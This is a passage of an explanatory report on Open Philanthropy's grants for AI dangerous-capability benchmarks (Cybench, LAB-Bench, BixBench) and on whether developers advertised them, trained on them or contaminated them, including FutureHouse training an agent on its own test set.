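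The foundation also wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, meaning that a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Many existing tests could only rule a risk out. For example, suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and all 10 pass an easy hacking test, along with 45 of the harmless ones. Every model that fails is harmless, but a model that passes has only an 18% chance of being dangerous. If only 7 of the dangerous models and 5 of the harmless ones pass a harder test, a model that passes has a 58% chance of being dangerous, but 3 of the 88 models that fail are dangerous too.

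A harder test therefore makes a high score more alarming and a low score less reassuring. Open Philanthropy wanted a single benchmark on which high scores would be alarming and low scores would indicate poor real-world performance. A benchmark with a range of difficulty can do both if testers use the easy tasks to clear weak models and the hard ones to warn of risk. The foundation acknowledged that hard tasks alone might not show that a risk exists, and that testers would probably also need to work with specialists and keep testing models after release.

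Open Philanthropy set the standard at tasks that take experts days because models had improved so quickly on recent tests. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, the best models scored below 2% when it was released, and OpenAI soon reported 25% for its o3 model. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, o3 scored 87.7%, compared with 69.7% for people with doctorates and 56% for the previous best model. Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI had run the FrontierMath test itself, with access to the benchmark and far more computing power than earlier models had used.

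Open Philanthropy cited LAB-Bench as a funded test that was saturated or close to it, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached or passed the human level in two of five categories. That was premature, since a model can match people and still be far from the top of a scale. In the later government test, o1 matched the experts in only one of the five categories. But Open Philanthropy was right that LAB-Bench was heading toward saturation, as FutureHouse's own account of the benchmark confirmed in 2026.

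Open Philanthropy wanted hacking benchmarks that cover a whole attack, from reconnaissance to final damage, with scores that correspond to the abilities of particular kinds of attacker. UK AISI had already built a scale of this sort, from no skill to the skill of a well-resourced nation state. AISI's tests of Claude and o1 had no tasks for the two highest levels, which it considered inherently difficult to test automatically.

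Open Philanthropy preferred private test sets because of contamination. It suggested that builders keep a representative part of each benchmark unpublished and measure the difference between public and private scores. UK AISI had made a similar comparison with Claude, which scored slightly lower on private challenges than on public ones. The model may have seen some public solutions in training, but the two sets were too small and too different for a firm conclusion.

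Keeping tasks private is difficult when the model runs on its developer's computers. To address this, the second call included "verifiable model auditing" in its third area of funding. In such an audit, an outside tester could run a secret test without learning how the model works, and the developer could prove, without seeing the test, that the tester had used the real model. Possible methods include secure hardware that neither party can inspect and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. Coefficient Giving thought this would need significant breakthroughs to work for leading models.

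Open Philanthropy cited the Claude report as evidence that government testers were using benchmarks it had funded. It also cited the report as an example of outside evaluators having too little time and access, which led to "rushed and uncertain" results.

The second area of funding was the science of evaluation. In 2023 Open Philanthropy had wanted benchmarks that would let people foresee dangerous abilities, but by 2025 it described capability evaluations as closer to snapshots of present performance, and said testers struggled to use them to predict what models would do next. It asked for research on how scores rise with computing power and better scaffolds, and on whether cheap tests could predict the results of expensive ones.

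### Acceleration in the second call

Open Philanthropy did not repeat its warning that the benchmarks might speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. It mentioned faster progress several times, but only as something that capable agents or the companies improving them might cause. The closest it came to the earlier concern was to suggest, in a list of possible projects, guidance on publishing test results that would avoid "turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets". This suggestion placed no conditions on the people who built the benchmarks.

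Open Philanthropy may have thought that Cotra's survey had settled the question, and the narrower subject gave it some reason to worry less. As Uesato had argued in the survey, tests of dangerous abilities are less useful to companies than tests of ordinary work. AI research, which came first on the foundation's new list, is the exception. In a footnote, Open Philanthropy wrote that developers have strong economic incentives to make their models better at AI research because that speeds up progress in every other field.

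The new terms also made some benchmarks more convenient for developers. In 2023, applicants could propose tests that were slow, expensive and graded by hand, which few companies would run hundreds of times during training. The second call gave extra credit for fine-grained scores, feedback from automatic graders while the agent works, and compatibility with widely used testing software. Private test sets offer some protection, since a company cannot train on tasks it has never seen, but it can still train on the public part. If that part is a realistic, automatically graded test of AI research, it is close to what the company would have built itself for training.

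## 2024 to 2026: whether the funded benchmarks became targets for developers

Most of the known benchmarks from the first call are public, so besides assessing risk, companies could use them to advertise their scores, check whether a change to a model had helped, or train the model on the tasks. Advertised scores are easy to find, but companies seldom describe their training in detail. The best-documented cases are Cybench and FutureHouse's biology tests. It is unclear whether developers advertised scores on BountyBench, CVE-Bench, CORE-Bench or RExBench, or trained on their tasks.

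### Scores as selling points

By late 2025, AI companies were citing some of these tests to promote their products. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) used Cybench to encourage security teams to adopt Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its *Claude for Life Sciences*, a product launch for laboratories and drug companies, cited ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench about faulty laboratory procedures. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), which announced a specialised model for biology and drug research, cited BixBench and LABBench2. The BixBench scores below come from The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*.

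| Benchmark | Model advertised | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% with ten attempts per task | 35.9% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025 |
| ProtocolQA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83% | 79% for people, 74% for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| BixBench | GPT-Rosalind | 75.1% | 73.2% for GPT-5.4 |
| LABBench2 | GPT-Rosalind | Ahead on 6 of 11 tasks | GPT-5.4 |

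Only Cybench and LAB-Bench are clearly linked to the request for proposals, because the grant to FutureHouse may have paid for little of the work on BixBench and LABBench2.

Some of these selling points are weak evidence of better models. OpenAI called its gain on CloningQA, the DNA-cloning tasks, its most notable on LABBench2. Laurent and colleagues wrote only 14 such tasks, although testers can supply the DNA sequences in three ways. One extra success out of 14 raises the score by seven points.

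A company may advertise a benchmark score it never aimed for, because companies run many tests on a finished model and can publish the flattering ones. But once a company has advertised a score, it has a reason to improve on it with its next model, and its competitors have a reason to beat it.

### Cybench and the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic also said that some of the work behind its Cybench result was done by a small research team trying to make Claude better at finding and repairing flaws in code and at testing the defences of simulated networks. Anthropic measured the effect with Cybench and CyberGym, the larger collection of real flaws, and said that outside tests helped ensure it was "not simply teaching to our own tests".

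This comes close to the use of reliable scores that Cotra had feared. But Anthropic did not say whether the team used Cybench to guide the research, running it repeatedly and keeping the changes that raised the score, or only checked the result at the end, which would have supplied little more than a number for the announcement.

Anthropic undertook the project mainly to help defenders benefit from AI before attackers gained an advantage. That summer, teams in a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, had used language models to search millions of lines of code and had found real, previously unknown flaws. Anthropic had also caught a criminal using Claude for large-scale data extortion. It would probably have pursued the same aim without Cybench.

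Anthropic also said that Claude's skill at capture-the-flag challenges was a by-product of building generally useful assistants. If so, Cybench itself had little to do with the first year of rising Cybench scores. But Anthropic has an interest in presenting a dangerous skill as unintended, and outsiders cannot check the claim.

The team avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation or writing malware. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more of Cybench's hacking challenges with one attempt per task than Claude Opus 4.1, released two months earlier, solved with ten. Either training in defence also improved the model's ability to attack, or general improvement raised both abilities. If the first explanation is right, a developer could speed up dangerous abilities while trying to do the opposite. The published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

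### FutureHouse trains an agent on its own test

The clearest case of training on a funded benchmark comes from FutureHouse, which built LAB-Bench. In December 2024, five months after LAB-Bench's release, FutureHouse researchers published *Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024), a set of training environments for scientific agents. Two of the environments were based on LAB-Bench categories. The one for SeqQA, which covers DNA and protein sequences, gave the agent software for tasks such as finding genes and simulating the joining of DNA fragments. The one for LitQA2 gave it a search tool and a store of research papers.

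They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that solved only 1% of the SeqQA tasks. Training had two stages:

- In behaviour cloning, a larger model attempted the questions, the researchers kept good attempts, and they trained the small model to imitate them. For SeqQA they used 2,841 attempts.
- In expert iteration, the small model attempted the questions itself. Software discarded attempts that scored below a threshold, and the researchers trained the model on the rest. They then repeated the process with the improved model.

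An answer key makes the second stage easy because a program can use it to decide which attempts to keep. FutureHouse wrote its key to measure agents, but the training software also used it to select which behaviour to reinforce.

The researchers tested the agent on questions they had not used for training. On LitQA2, its accuracy rose from 30% to 72%. On SeqQA, they ran the agent many times on each question and took the most common answer, which gave 86% accuracy with 32 attempts and 89% with 945. Each attempt cost about $0.00066, so 945 attempts cost about 62 cents per question, compared with $4 to $12 for the people who had answered the same kind of question for FutureHouse.

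Narayanan and colleagues compared the 89% with the previous highest reported score, 87%, from the American and British institutes' safety test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though they acknowledged that the conditions were not identical. Within about six weeks, a result that governments had published to inform risk assessment had become a record for agent builders to beat.

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have paid for the training. The Aviary paper credits a public computing programme and Eric and Wendy Schmidt, who also supported LAB-Bench. But Open Philanthropy had paid for work on the questions. Its ban on projects mainly about agent design did not stop the grantee from using them in such a project with other funding.

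The same paper weakened LAB-Bench's main protection against contamination, its private questions. Narayanan and colleagues tested their agent on 49 of them, from LitQA2, and then published them along with their previously unreleased SeqQA questions. This let other researchers check the results, but the questions could no longer reveal contamination in models trained afterward. Open Philanthropy could have required grantees to keep such questions private for a few years.

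Narayanan and colleagues already suspected that the public LitQA2 questions had leaked into the data used to train large models. Some websites had copied the questions without their canary string, a unique sequence of characters that benchmark builders often include so that developers can find a test and remove it from their training data.

Edison Scientific, a company spun off from FutureHouse, is using Aviary to train an agent that analyses biological data in an electronic notebook, according to NVIDIA's *How to Train Scientific Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. Edison built the notebook environment as a testbed and introduced BixBench with it. NVIDIA does not say whether the agent trained on BixBench's own questions, and Edison may have used similar ones. Edison's *Accelerating science at scale* describes training agents in Aviary's environments for Kosmos, the company's research agent.

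By this time, the same software could serve as both a test and a training environment. NVIDIA recommends its NeMo Gym library to people who want to "seamlessly transition between evaluation, agent optimization, and training". A benchmark builder who publishes tasks in such a format has done much of the work of preparing them for training.

A small model that answers questions about DNA does not by itself bring powerful AI much closer. An agent that can carry out a long research project in any field is a larger worry, and Edison's work is closer to that, although the company concentrates on science. Open Philanthropy's largest listed grant supported FutureHouse, which was going to build such agents anyway, so the money may have affected how well FutureHouse could measure its progress more than whether it made progress.

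Other grantees tuned agents on their own benchmarks mainly to get a fair first score, as the Princeton group did when it added hints to its CORE-Bench agent. It is unclear whether Neubig's company used his funded benchmark to improve OpenHands, the possibility that prompted the forum objection of July 2024.

### How much the funded tests added to existing targets

One commenter in that forum discussion had argued that developers would aim at some other benchmark if the funded ones did not exist. The dates support this for software engineering. SWE-bench, which Narasimhan co-created before receiving the Princeton grant, tests whether models can repair real bugs in open-source software. It appeared in October 2023, a month before the call, so developers of coding agents already had a demanding, automatically scored test, and another one could change their direction only slightly.

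Companies also build their own tests. Anthropic explained in *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* that it wrote the new benchmark because BixBench and similar ones did not quite test whether a model could find creative solutions to messy research problems. OpenAI produced LifeSciBench, which covers six areas of biological research, and MedChemBench, for drug chemistry. LifeSciBench is a capability target for OpenAI, which says in *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* that it uses the benchmark "to align progress with the needs and realities of life sciences research".

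NVIDIA estimates that training an AI scientist takes hundreds to thousands of different tasks, each with its own way of checking the answer, and companies now pay outside firms to build environments. Adding Cybench's 40 tasks to a developer's collection of 2,000 would increase it by 2%. The effect on the model would probably be similarly small unless the new tasks taught something the others did not.

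This argument is weaker for hacking and AI research, which had fewer public tests in 2023. By October 2025, Anthropic had been tracking Cybench for over a year, while CyberGym had existed for only a few months. Without Cybench, the company would have had to rely on easier public collections or assemble its own. Assembling its own would not have been very hard, since competition organisers had already published the challenges and detailed solutions. The Stanford team's main contribution was to choose good challenges and make them run reliably together. That would save a large company a few weeks or months of work, and might give a small one something it could not have built.

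Public tests can also help companies design better private ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both justified their biology benchmarks by pointing out what existing tests lacked. They presumably learned some of this from using BixBench and LABBench2. If so, they might not have had equally good targets without the public tests.

The form of the funded tests also made them easy to train on. The call had allowed grading by hand, but most of the grantees' known benchmarks use automatic scoring. For the sequence questions in LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues wrote 20 templates and filled each with 20 different sets of data to make 400 questions. Anyone who rebuilt the templates could produce thousands more the same way, so a company that avoided the published questions on principle could still train on close copies. Developers can also readily adapt a public test. Laurent and colleagues mention that OpenAI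 made its own version of ProtocolQA in which the model has to write an answer, though they do not suggest that OpenAI trained on it.

The substitution argument therefore works well for the software and office-work grants that the forum post criticised, at least for software. It works less well for hacking and research, which received most of the money. Companies have less commercial interest in dangerous skills, which partly offsets the lack of alternatives, except where those skills also sell. By 2025 Anthropic was advertising security work, and OpenAI would soon be advertising biology.

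### Why rising scores prove little

Scores on Cybench and LAB-Bench rose quickly after their release, but models were improving at almost everything. A larger model with better general reasoning will solve more hacking challenges even if its developers do not know about Cybench. Allowing more attempts or using better scaffolds also raises scores.

A comparison with similar unpublished tasks would be more informative. If a developer's models improved from 30% to 70% on a public benchmark but from 30% to 55% on private tasks of the same difficulty, the extra 15 points would suggest that the developer trained on the public tasks or that they leaked into the training data.

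No published comparison of this kind isolates the effect of a funded benchmark on a leading model. UK AISI's comparison of public and private hacking challenges was inconclusive. The drop in scores from LAB-Bench to LABBench2 does not measure how much the models had learned from the old questions, because Laurent and colleagues deliberately made the new tasks harder. OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind on unpublished RNA sequences from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, and the best of ten attempts beat more than 95% of earlier human scores on one task. The model could not have memorised the answers to those tasks, but OpenAI reported no matching public test to compare the result with.

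Even a good comparison would miss the harm Cotra feared most. The extra 15 points in the example measure what the model learned about the public tasks and could not use elsewhere. If training on those tasks also made the model better at hacking in general, its score on the private tasks would rise too, and the benchmark would have caused part of the other 25-point gain.

FutureHouse's experiment shows that this can happen. Narayanan and colleagues found that their agent did better on the SeqQA questions it had trained on than on those it had not, which they took as a sign of some overfitting. But the agent also became far better at the unseen questions, so it had learned the underlying skill too, which the gap alone would not have shown. Because the unseen questions followed the same patterns as the training questions, the result shows transfer to similar problems, not to biology as a whole.

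The best evidence would be disclosures from developers about whether they trained a model on a benchmark's tasks or copies of them, how often they ran the benchmark during development, and which changes to the model they kept because of the score. Anthropic's post about Claude Sonnet 4.5 names the skills the team worked on and the tests it used afterwards, but not the tasks in its training data. FutureHouse's account is complete, but it describes a small model that nobody considers dangerous.

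### Criticism and defence since 2025

Few people have written about this call's effect on AI progress since the forum discussion of July 2024. Public debate about funding capability tests has mostly been over whether the tests are useful. For instance, a 2025 commenter on *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* thought the tests could not support decisions and helped companies look responsible.

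That objection is more serious given FutureHouse's use of LAB-Bench. If the scores change no decisions, the funder has paid for training material and advertising, and the public has received nothing that would justify even a small increase in risk. The objection applies even if the acceleration is small, provided the benefits are smaller. Its weak point is the claim that the scores change nothing, since sceptics of the AI companies, as well as the companies themselves, use test results to argue about AI.

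Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview dangerous enough to launch an initiative of more than $100 million to secure important software. In 2026, sceptics accused the company of exaggerating the model's cyber capabilities, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence in response. Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of hacking benchmarks, a comparison that was possible only because both models had been tested on the same ones. Cybench was already saturated, but other public tests served the purpose that Open Philanthropy had intended for its benchmarks.

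Anthropic offered another defence in its post for cyber defenders. Outside tests are a check on a company that might otherwise improve its models only on its own tests. If Open Philanthropy and others stopped paying for them, companies would still have targets, such as LifeSciBench, but would choose the tasks themselves.

Anthropic also asked outside groups for more tests of defensive skills. A funder could respond by paying for public tests of how well agents repair software, which would help defenders. But the companies trying to raise their scores would use these tests most, and Claude's results on Cybench suggest that training a model to defend may also make it better at attacking.
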